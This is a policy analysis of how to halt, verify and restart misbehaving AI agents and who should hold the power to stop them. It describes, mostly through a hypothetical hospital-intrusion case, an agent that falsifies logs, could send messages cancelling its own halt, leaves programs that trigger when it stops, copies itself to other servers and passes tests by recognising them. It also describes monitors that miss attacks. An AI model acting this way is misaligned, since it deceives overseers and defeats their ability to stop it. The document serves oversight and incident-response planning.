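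Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop. Software makers therefore need to get fixes onto users' computers sooner after publishing them. Hospitals may find this difficult because they often have to test an update before installing it on medical equipment.

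Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI suggests that defenders use the most capable closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. But halting a closed model for everyone also deprives defenders of it, as happened with Mythos 5 in June.

Preparation is less useful against a danger such as a new pathogen, where a single success could cause enormous harm. For most services, Perez recommends fallbacks that do not depend on AI. An ambulance service could train its dispatchers to sort calls by hand, and a hospital could keep paper forms and a recent offline copy of its patient records.

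## Carrying out a halt, checking that it worked and restarting

Responders who can still stop a system have to do so without causing new harm. The table divides the work into six steps and suggests who should take each one when several companies share control. These assignments are inferences, because most published guidance covers a single organisation testing its own agents.

| Step | Who should act |
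|---|---|
| 1. Choose the least disruptive action that will be enough | Whoever coordinates the response, after asking each company what it can stop |
| 2. Confirm that the order is genuine | Every company that receives it, separately |
| 3. Preserve evidence | Each company and each victim, for its own records |
| 4. Stop the parts in a safe order | The deployer moves essential work elsewhere, then the deployer and host stop the system |
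| 5. Check that everything has stopped | Somebody who did not carry out the halt |
| 6. Set the conditions for a restart | Whoever ordered the halt, with advice from the person who checked it |

The US standards body NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guide to cover AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at a NIST workshop said responders need clear responsibilities across suppliers.

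### From the choice of action to the stop

Choosing an action is easier if a company has worked out its options beforehand. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, recommends making a decision tree that shows what the company can isolate without breaking a working service, and the consequences of doing nothing.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from the same workshop that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many tools and services. Revoking the agent's credentials could stop more of its activity and disturb fewer people.

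Next, each company has to check that the order is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to test whether agents obey such orders. The method inserts a shutdown request into a recorded task and lets the agent check the request's cryptographic signature. Without a signature, a tester can't tell whether an agent that keeps working is resisting its operator or sensibly ignoring text that a stranger planted.

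The controls outside the agent must also be able to check the signature on an order, so that they can stop the agent if it refuses a genuine one. The people involved need a similar safeguard, because an agent that controls the firm's email could send the landlord a message cancelling the halt. The landlord should therefore confirm any such message by calling two named people at the firm, using phone numbers written in the lease.

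On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the agencies advise organisations to preserve the model's weights and its working environment as far as an investigation requires. Preservation matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model can respond differently to the same input, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened.

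Switching off a computer erases its working memory, so responders should disconnect it from the network, copy the memory and then switch it off. At one gigabyte a second, copying the 640 gigabytes of chip memory in an eight-chip server would take about 11 minutes.

Investigators may also need older records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, points out that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police and nobody noticed for 72 days. By then, a victim that deletes its logs after 30 days would have none from the incident to show investigators.

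Stopping an agent may leave its work running. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains that an agent may have delegated tasks to other agents, scheduled future actions or started separate programs. Lu proposes that a controller keep a record of all this work where the agents cannot change it. To halt an agent, the controller would cancel its running and pending tasks, disable its schedules and revoke its access. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement would take over before the agent stops.

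One of Lu's examples shows why the order matters. A program might start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent first would trigger that task, so responders have to disable the program beforehand. But Lu wrote for evaluators who control the whole test environment. In the Brown University case, such a program could be running on a hospital's computer, where neither the firm nor the landlord can disable it.

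### What trading halts show about partial stops

The US stock market had a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September, the two federal market regulators found that a mutual fund company had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. As other traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the program sold faster.

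At 2:45 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had switched many shares to slower, partly manual trading, but other exchanges continued to trade them electronically. Many firms' programs had also stopped trading, which removed buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

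The regulators attributed the collapse in individual shares mainly to the loss of buyers, so the New York exchange's slowdown was at most part of the cause. The existing market-wide halts applied only to falls of at least 10%, and the market had fallen slightly less than that.

After the flash crash of May 2010, regulators made US stock exchanges halt trading together. From June 2010, if the price of a large company's shares moved 10% in five minutes, the exchange that listed them paused trading and every other exchange had to do the same. A system introduced in 2013 blocks trades outside a moving price band, and pauses trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now usually stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day.

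Restarting trading together proved harder. On 24 August 2015, the new system paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, some of which paused again after reopening.

These rules work because every exchange sees the same prices, answers to the same regulator and knows which exchange declares the pause. A developer that serves its own model could declare a pause as the listing exchange does. Nobody could do so for the licensed agent, and the companies that host its parts have no shared source of information. A pause also keeps a trading program from trading until the market reopens, whereas an agent that loses one server could use the time to move to another.

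### Process plants and the Lac-Mégantic train

Chemical plants follow a fixed shutdown sequence because a sudden stop can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Perez describes the layers of protection around that sequence. An operator responds to an alarm first. If that fails, an automatic system brings the plant to a defined safe state, and relief valves and physical barriers provide further protection. In many plants, losing power or a control signal also triggers the safe shutdown. By contrast, the program in Lu's example starts working when it loses the signal.

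None of this helps if people misread the alarm. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff blamed rising pressure on a familiar drainage problem, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

An AI company could copy a chemical plant's written shutdown sequence, trained staff and defined safe state. But engineers know what a chemical reactor contains and can predict how it will behave. An AI agent creates new tasks as it runs, so a sequence written last year may omit a task that needs to be stopped. Unlike chemicals, an agent could also work against a shutdown. In 2017, attackers planted malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. An agent with access to its own shutdown controls could tamper with them without outside help.

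The railway disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows how a halt can remove what was keeping a system safe. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. The locomotive later caught fire. According to Perez, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 am the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

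The firefighters handled the fire correctly, but nobody at the scene made sure the train would stay in place without the locomotive. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on securing unattended trains. Anyone halting an AI system should similarly check what depends on it. For example, if a hospital uses an agent to adjust the flow of patients' medication, someone has to take over before the agent stops.

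The comparison has limits. A train can only roll along its track, and extra hand brakes would have held this one, but an agent may have left programs on hundreds of computers, including some that responders may not know about. The engineer also had time to secure the train before he left, while someone stopping an agent in the middle of an attack may have to accept some risk to other services.

### Checking that a model has stopped

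Responders can use records that the agent cannot change to check whether a model is still running. A host can see whether the processors are busy, and a network company can see whether traffic continues. Victims can watch for new logins. The investigator should also try the cancelled credentials to confirm that they no longer work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Sentry, an Nvidia design that watches agents from a separate processor outside the host machine. Nvidia says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary.

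The absence of an alarm from a monitor is, on its own, weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Axios reports that the monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in every trial and that it caught only eight of the 40 every time.

Suppose responders think there is a 20% chance that some part of an agent survived the halt, and their monitor would detect it half the time. If the monitor stays silent, the chance of survival is still

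(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%

A second, independent monitor that also raises no alert would reduce it to about 6%. If both monitors rely on the same records, the second may barely reduce it.

Lu wants someone independent of whoever performed the shutdown to do this check, and advises doing it afterwards so that it does not delay an urgent stop.

### Checking that a model has been deleted

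Showing that nobody has kept a copy is harder. An inspector can test one machine with a method that Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described in 2010. The inspector sends the machine enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks questions it can answer only if it stored all the data. A correct answer shows that the machine had no room left for the old contents. For an AI server, the inspector would have to fill the disks as well, and the test would not detect a copy in another building.

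If a firm stored its weights only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes even forgotten backups useless. But the firm had to decrypt the weights to run the model, and somebody could have copied them then. Network records might reveal the copying. Sending a 100-gigabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes and causes a noticeable burst of traffic. At one gigabyte an hour, the transfer takes about four days and could go unnoticed among ordinary traffic.

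In May 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete any model or algorithm developed with biometric data taken from its customers' photographs. Everalbum had used the photographs to train facial recognition without proper consent, and deleting only the photographs would have left the company with the model. Everalbum had 90 days to confirm each deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury.

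The commission had to rely on that statement because, as Perez points out, an outsider cannot easily confirm that a model is gone. Someone can copy the weights quickly, and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. The commission's later order against Rite Aid also relied on a sworn statement.

The threat of prosecution discourages a company from lying, but it does not help when the company is mistaken. In the Brown case, the firm's chief executive could honestly swear that the agent was gone, because the agent's false logs indicated that it was.

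Deleting the weights can also conflict with an investigation, because investigators may need them to find out what went wrong. An independent custodian could keep one encrypted copy offline and destroy it when the investigation ends, but until then nobody should describe the model as deleted.

### Conditions for restarting

A restart can undo a successful halt. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident from continuing, from neutralisation, which removes its cause. If responders relax containment before removing the cause, they face the same incident again, and a hostile system may have left dormant copies that reactivate.

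Under the practices published in October, operators should confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an organisation should resume only when its leaders accept the remaining risk. When several companies control the system, it is unclear whose leaders should decide. If each company restarts its own part when it is ready, the least cautious ones could bring most of the system back. A safer rule would keep every part off until all the companies agree or an authority overrules any that refuse.

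The conditions for restarting a halted AI system could follow those used in aviation. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 787 without setting a date for its return. Perez notes that airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method, even though the accident investigation was unfinished. The 737 MAX and Fable 5 also returned only after a repair. The equivalent for AI would be to require a test showing that the fault no longer occurs, then gradually restore the system's tools and network access. Unlike a battery, however, an AI model may pass because it recognises the test.

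### A timetable for the licensed agent

The timetable below is invented. It assumes that the agent still runs only on the firm's leased machines and has not hidden where its traffic comes from. Hour 0 is when staff at one hospital find a login that none of them created.

| Hours | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Hospital | Saves its logs, blocks the login and traces the connection to the data centre |
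| 4–6 | Landlord | Calls the hospital back on a published number, identifies the firm as the tenant and saves its traffic records |
| 6–10 | Firm | Compares these records with its own logs, finds that its logs are false and orders a halt |
| 10–11 | Landlord | Confirms the order with two people at the firm and unplugs all its network cables |
| 11–15 | Firm and an outside investigator | Copy the machines' memory and disks, then stop the program and the model |
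| 11–35 | CISA and the breached organisations | CISA warns them, using the landlord's records; they cancel the logins and remove anything the agent left |
| 35–59 | Outside investigator | Checks the firm's machines and watches for new activity for a day |

The landlord isolates the agent at hour 11, but the halt is not complete until hour 59. Lu would have the hospitals remove any program waiting for the agent's signal before the landlord disconnects the agent. But warning several hundred organisations would take another day, during which the agent could keep attacking, so the landlord disconnects it first and CISA starts sending warnings immediately.

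Removing one party at a time shows whose absence matters most.

| Who is missing | What happens instead | Agent isolated at |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The timetable above | Hour 11 |
| Developer | No change, because it controls neither the agent nor the machines | Hour 11 |
| Landlord | A network company takes 24 hours to identify the firm, which unplugs its own cables | Hour 33 |
| Firm | The landlord waits 72 hours for a court order | Hour 79 |
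| Victims | Nobody reports a break-in for another week | Hour 179 |

The longest delay comes from victims not reporting, because everyone else is waiting for evidence that only the victims have. With these figures, an uncooperative firm would cause a longer delay than the victims only if at least one of them reported within about three days.

The firm's refusal is easier to plan for. If the lease let the landlord disconnect a tenant on good-faith suspicion, the landlord could isolate the agent at hour 7, four hours sooner than with the firm's help, but mistaken disconnections would be more likely. No contract can replace a victim's report, though a public office that accepts reports and knows which data centres to call could make reporting easier.

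The investigator might still need the developer's help to work out what the fine-tuning changed. The firm will probably never run this agent again, but it will want its machines back. The landlord should reconnect them only after the investigator's check.

### When the halt does the harm

A halt can hurt people who depend on the system. Hospitals and banks may use the same model for many tasks. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to list the processes that rely on each model, along with the provider and the data involved. He expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Guccione's company sells security software, but such a list is still useful, because a hospital cannot arrange a substitute for a model it does not know it is using.

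A substitute may also fail when everyone needs it at once. Suppose the halted model handled 40% of hospitals' AI work, and two others handle 30% each and could each increase their work by a fifth. Together they could take on another 12% of the total, less than a third of what the halted model did. The rest would have to wait or be done by people. Providers should therefore decide beforehand whose requests come first, so that emergency departments are served before advertising agencies.

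Few organisations seem to have practised stopping an agent. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, cited by ITPro, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The software company sells products for managing such risks, and its respondents may not be typical. A hospital could learn more by switching off one AI service for an hour on a quiet afternoon and seeing what stops working.

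A deployer that has a substitute for the AI system is more willing to order a halt, and Gruetzemacher expects the same of officials who think the damage will be manageable. Under the earlier formula, if a halt would prevent $10 million of harm when the danger is real and cost $5 million when it isn't, halting is worthwhile when the chance of real danger exceeds 33%. If good fallbacks cut the cost of a needless halt to $500,000, the threshold falls to about 5%.

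### Liability for stopping and for not stopping

A company deciding whether to halt an AI system or wait may face legal claims either way. Customers who lose a service can sue for breach of contract, and they know who they are and what they lost. Strangers harmed by a system that kept running have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and that stopping in time would have prevented their loss. The company may therefore see less legal risk in waiting, even when waiting is more dangerous.

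In the Brown case, the firm would be in a weak position if it ignored the hospital's warning, because it runs the agent. The landlord's duty to the hospital is much less certain, since landlords are not usually liable for their tenants' conduct. A law could protect companies that halt a system in good faith after checking the order and the evidence, but it should not excuse a company that harmed people by skipping those checks.

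Contracts cannot settle every claim. A developer's terms may limit what it owes a hospital for a sudden halt, but the hospital's patients never agreed to those terms. Patients would more likely sue the hospital than the developer, particularly if the hospital had no fallback.

Customers may also have trouble challenging a halt. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed companies' public documents in May 2026 and found that Anthropic can slow, suspend or end access for customers who break its usage policy, but found no documented appeal process. OpenAI gives customers notice before retiring a model, though the notice period varies and OpenAI does not automatically move their work to another model.

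When a firm withdraws an AI agent's authority, it should tell the banks and suppliers that deal with the agent. Under ordinary agency law, a deal the agent makes afterwards can still bind the firm if the other side reasonably believed the authority continued. It is not settled whether courts will apply that rule to software agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes writing the power to withdraw authority into contracts as a legal kill switch, which would not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation.

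Governments can also order a halt that proves too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order because the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The court called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs.

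A company that loses money by obeying a mistaken halt order may have little chance of compensation, because US law generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions. An order would do less damage and be easier to defend in court if it covered only the system that failed and included a reason and a condition for lifting it.

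## Who should hold the power to halt

The timetable for the licensed agent works because the firm, the landlord and the hospitals all cooperate. Reform proposals differ over who should be able to overrule a party that refuses or does nothing. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and what would justify using it.

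### One public authority

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. In an op-ed defending the bill, Lieu argues that the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows why the country needs it. Officials had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies, and they had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected users worldwide. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. A single office would also give a breached hospital one number to call, and it has more reason than a company to consider the harm to everyone.

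An official could also abuse this power. When the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic, a judge found that the Pentagon was probably retaliating unlawfully for the company's speech. An official with the same motive could do much more damage if they could shut down the company's products. According to *Reason*, a proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed in 2010 partly because people feared that government control of the internet could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

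Supporters can reply that the government already has such a power and only lacks rules for using it. Rozenshtein said this about the June directive, according to Small Wars Journal's summary. A statute that specified the grounds for a halt and provided for court review would restrict officials more than the export rules did. But the bill amends the Homeland Security Act and does not appear to limit export controls, so an official who found its conditions inconvenient could presumably use export controls again.

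A central authority can also fail without any bad motive. Perez points out that an authority with power over every part of a system would need a working line of communication with each company, a plan for the order in which the companies act, and a way to check that each part has stopped. In his view, splitting the power among several agencies makes this even harder.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed similar trade-offs for international bodies in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a central body has more political power and avoids duplicated work, but can be slow and brittle and struggles to combine strict rules with wide membership. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than having many bodies.

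This suggests that an international authority for halting AI systems would have weak powers if both the United States and China were members. A national office avoids that problem, but relying on a single office is riskier in an emergency than in ordinary rule-making. If the AI agent deceives the one official who can order a halt, nobody else may be able to order one in time.

### A stop at every control point

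Perez proposes "plural interruptibility", under which every party that controls part of a system would have a legal duty to keep that part stoppable and to stop it when ordered. The party that gives the order need not be the one that carries it out. For example, a regulator could order a landlord to use a disconnection procedure that the landlord was already legally required to maintain.

In an emergency, an agency could order the interruption of a specific activity by cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also set the conditions for restarting the system and name who may certify that they have been met. Everyone whose action is needed to stop a system would have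 to be bound by a shared plan before the system went into use.

This proposal covers a case that a power over developers cannot. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an op-ed against the Kill Switch Act, opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people who run it. Ordering those people to shut it down would achieve nothing, but a host or landlord could still cut the connection.

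Orders to hosts would also cover many copies of large open-weight models, because few people can run these models without a host, but would not cover a small model on a home computer.

Political scientists call a system polycentric when it has many independent centres of decision-making. Elinor Ostrom studied such systems in American policing and found that small and medium-sized departments generally served their neighbourhoods better than large ones, but that crime laboratories and radio dispatch worked better when departments shared them.

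The same division of labour could work for halting. Each company knows its own machines and should be able to stop them, while a shared office could trace agents, keep the list of contacts and check the result. However, Ostrom's successful cases often involved people who could watch each other and expected to deal with each other again. A landlord in Virginia and a cloud company in Singapore may never have dealt with each other.

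Scholars disagree about how well systems with many centres of authority cope with a crisis. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that dispersed vetoes make a system harder to manipulate from the centre. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) accepts that dividing authority protects against tyranny, but adds that distributed systems handle large shocks poorly. Both points can be true of halting, because a veto that prevents an official from abusing a shutdown order can also block a necessary one.

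Perez describes how a voluntary coalition handled one crisis, the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Each infected machine looked for instructions at a changing list of internet addresses, so a coalition of antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers tried to block those addresses. The worm's makers then released a version that could choose from 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 registries. The coalition largely kept the makers from using the infected machines, but millions of machines stayed infected. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit."

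*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes polycentric governance, which participants adopt voluntarily, from federated governance, in which a common framework binds every organisation. By these definitions, the Conficker coalition was polycentric. Perez's proposal is federated because it would keep many separate bodies able to act but would not let them leave.

The shared plan is the weakest part of the proposal. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a chain of suppliers and customers beyond which a company cannot see who is involved. If they are right, nobody could write a complete list of the parties needed for a halt. An agent makes this worse, because it can sign up for a new service after the companies have agreed on the plan. The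 companies could partly solve this if each listed only its direct suppliers and customers. A responder could then follow the chain, but following it would take time.

If more people can order or carry out a halt, an impostor has more people to imitate, so checking that each order is genuine would matter even more.

Perez also wants the authority to get better evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider before it tells the authority. Perez would have it tell both at once. A credible report from a deployer would oblige the authority to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Perez would also let deployers see how the provider had tested the system. These changes would help a bank that finds a fault in a product it bought. Although Perez criticises AI laws for ignoring what bystanders know, the changes would do less for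 the hospitals in the Brown University case, which are victims of the agent rather than its deployers.

Perez would also delay certain irreversible actions, because some halts will fail. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or a computer could temporarily keep deleted files recoverable. If banks held the agent's bogus consulting fees for three days, the landlord's disconnection would allow the last three days' payments to be stopped, but not those from earlier weeks. Perez would delay only actions dangerous enough to justify the inconvenience, and would make exceptions where waiting would itself be harmful.

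### Companies, courts and existing law

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes a government-mandated switch. He accepts that companies sometimes need to shut down their own systems. But he told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the Kill Switch Act to stop an intrusion immediately, and far more likely to misuse the power or create new problems. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer.

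The attack on Hugging Face supports his doubts about speed. When the attack ended, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so an official would not have known which company to order to halt. His warning about a false baseline is also plausible, particularly if a law requires only that a switch exist. A law could reduce that danger by requiring regular drills timed by an outsider.

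Thierer also argues that American rules would not apply to Chinese systems and could put American companies at a disadvantage. He compares the bill to drone regulation, which he blames for leaving the United States without a commercial drone industry. The comparison is weak because his complaint is that drone companies waited years for permission to fly, whereas the Kill Switch Act would let a company sell its model without waiting for approval. The largest developers can already withdraw models they serve themselves, so requiring them to have that ability would be a small burden on them.

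Relying on companies leaves the decision to halt a system with people who bear only part of the harm. In 340 of the incidents Perez coded, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. Thierer's side could answer that courts can correct this by making companies pay for harm they should have prevented, and that the prospect of paying would make them act sooner.

Liability works only up to the amount a company can pay. Suppose the licensed agent threatens $500 million of damage, a needless halt would cost $1 million, and the firm is worth $20 million. For society, halting is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 0.2%. The firm can lose at most $20 million, so its threshold is about 4.8%, even if courts work perfectly. Liability would therefore influence a large developer more than a mid-sized firm. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, since an insurer would also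 have reason to demand a working way to halt the agent.

This position may also be hard to maintain politically. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused.

### A legal process with evidence and review

After the June directive, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. According to Perez, the company wanted a legal process based on technical evidence, with clear, fair and public rules. These conditions concern how an authority should use its power, so they could be combined with either a single authority or a wider set of duties.

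The main advantage of a public process is that other companies can learn from it, which they could not do with the secret June directive. A published standard would let a developer test for the relevant weaknesses before release and prepare the evidence it would need to restore service. Officials would also have to explain their decisions to a court, which would make it harder for them to punish a company for its politics.

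Requiring a hearing before a halt could give an agent that is breaking into hospital systems time to do more damage, and the developer has a commercial reason to delay the decision by demanding more proof. The developer also holds many of the technical facts, so a process that relies on those facts could leave it with much of the control.

A law can reduce delay by letting officials act first and requiring review afterwards. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to obey an order while it asked for reconsideration. The law could also require stronger evidence for a longer halt. Suppose a halt costs $2 million a day and would prevent $100 million of harm if the danger is real. Under the earlier formula, a three-day halt is worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 6%, but a 30-day halt is worthwhile only if it exceeds about 38%. The law could therefore let an agency order a three-day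 halt on a credible warning, but require it to convince a judge before extending the halt to a month.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the government may refuse to publish evidence that would teach criminals how to misuse a model or reveal how the government learned of the danger. A judge could examine that evidence privately, as American courts already do in some national-security cases. The company would have trouble answering evidence it could not see, but this would still be better than having no judge review it.

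### Independent people who can refuse

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, start with the people who run an organisation. They say that control requires someone who can notice a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, and who has something to lose by not doing so. They propose putting an independent team inside each leading AI company, with the same access as employees and the power to stop three things:

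- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox.

The evaluators Amodei proposed in September would have access and the right to publish their findings, but no power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to auditors and would prefer a team modeled on bank supervisors, who can move from a question to a warning to an order. All participating companies would contribute to a fund that pays the team, so that no company could punish its supervisors by withholding money. The person with the power to stop a system would not report to the chief executive.

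This is partly an answer to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who knew nothing, while blaming the whole organisation lets each member escape blame. Thompson argued for judging officials individually by what they did and could have known. He did not accept "someone else would have done it" as a general excuse.

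Companies that fail to stop an AI system can make the same excuse. Under Thompson's approach, a landlord would be responsible for ignoring the hospital's call, even if the firm ignored it too, but a utility that had no warning would not be blamed. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want every important decision to have a named owner. A company's account of who can stop its systems would have to include a name, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped or tested anything would have to say so. OpenAI's announcement of Control Room meets only part of this standard, because it gives a number, 35 seconds, but no independent test.

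Supervisors can also fail to use a power they have. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but did not use its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing decisions not to act, and judging people by whether they followed a sound process, because punishing bad outcomes encourages people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. A supervisor who fears blame might stop too many systems or avoid taking on difficult ones.

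The supervisors would also depend on the company for information, and many would probably have worked for an AI company. Their authority would come from a contract, so a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge these problems and want legislation eventually, but they think contracts could come first, as they did in American banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that examined members when rumours spread and could expel those that failed.

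As evidence that checks on power can start small and grow, the paper lists 50 older ones, from football referees to quarantine, and reports that almost all began as a single rule. Its authors chose familiar examples, so the list cannot show how many similar rules were abandoned or never worked. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

This proposal would do less than the others to halt a system already in use, because starting a training run and releasing a model both come before deployment. A supervisor at OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the attack in July if somebody had passed on the warnings from May and June. In the Brown case, a supervisor at the developer would have no power over the licensed copy, and the mid-sized firm would not have a supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that an open-weight model has no single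 company in which to place a supervisor.

### Letting permission lapse

Under all these proposals, a system normally runs until someone stops it. The default could instead be that it stops unless someone renews its permission to run. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed an "operating license" of this kind for AI chips, according to Axios.

Reversing the default changes how many parties it takes to stop a system. If the system runs until all five parties halt it, one refusal can keep it going, but if all five must renew its permission, one refusal stops it. A party that fails to act because it is asleep, unreachable or afraid to decide would then also stop the system, whereas today it would leave it running.

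Perez sees this as a partial answer to laws that let a company judge the danger it poses. A company would have to persuade someone else to renew its permission, so it would have a reason to produce evidence. He adds that the result depends on who decides on renewal and what evidence they see.

Wrongful stops would become more common, because any party could cause one by mistake, even just by missing a deadline. Suppose each party has to renew every week and forgets one time in 500. At least one accidental stop would occur in about 10% of years with a single party, and in 41% if all five have to renew. A few days' grace would prevent most of these accidents, but it would delay every deliberate halt by the same amount.

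The people who renew permission may also stop paying attention. If an office of 50 people had to review 10,000 agents a week, each agent would get 12 minutes. The staff would probably approve nearly all of them, so the agents would again run until someone objected.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a software version that would not need new chips or a new agency. Every agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless someone renewed it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, and only about a fifth had a process for retiring agents. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and they advise treating its figures as rough.

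In the Brown case, putting an expiry date only on the agent would achieve little, because the firm would read the false logs and renew it. Expiry dates on logins would help more. If each hospital cancelled new logins after 30 days unless an employee vouched for them, many of the agent's logins would stop working without anyone having to find them. The agent could still create new ones or impersonate the employee.

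A rule that a system stops unless its permission to run is renewed makes most sense where an accidental stop does little harm, such as in research or a new agent's first weeks. For a system that adjusts patients' medication, a missed renewal could be more dangerous than the fault the rule was meant to guard against. Perez's emergency orders use the same idea to protect companies, since the halt lapses unless the agency renews it.

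### Comparing the proposals

The entries below are judgements based on the proposals' terms and on the earlier cases. Nobody has tried most of these arrangements on AI.

| Proposal | Speed | Protection against abuse | Copies and foreign operators | If the holder fails to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public authority | Hours, once it has evidence and the company obeys | Depends on the stated grounds and the courts | Reaches what domestic developers serve; misses most other copies | Possibly nobody else can order a halt |
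| A stop at every control point | Minutes at one company; longer if several must act | Orders expire and need reasons, but more people can misuse a stop | Reaches copies on domestic rented machines; misses home computers and foreign hosts | Others can still stop their own parts |
| Companies, courts and existing law | Minutes if the company is willing; days or longer if it is not | Adds no new government power, but leaves the old ones | Reaches whatever each company controls, including abroad | The system runs until a court or regulator acts |
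| A legal process with review | Hours if review comes after the order | Strong, unless the evidence stays secret | Depends on which companies the law covers | A deadline can force a decision, but not a correct one |
| Independent supervisors | Fast inside a company that has one | Strong against officials; weaker against the company's influence | Misses copies outside the company | The decision returns to the company's managers |
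| Permission that lapses | As slow as the renewal period | Weak against anyone who withholds renewal | Misses unlicensed chips and unregistered agents | The system stops |

Who holds the power to halt matters most when the firm in the Brown case refuses to act. In the earlier timetable, the landlord knew which tenant was responsible by hour 6, but waited 72 hours for a court order and isolated the agent at hour 79. The Kill Switch Act would not change that, because it covers neither the firm nor the landlord. If the firm's chips needed week-long licences that a regulator could refuse to renew, the machines would stop at about hour 90 on average.

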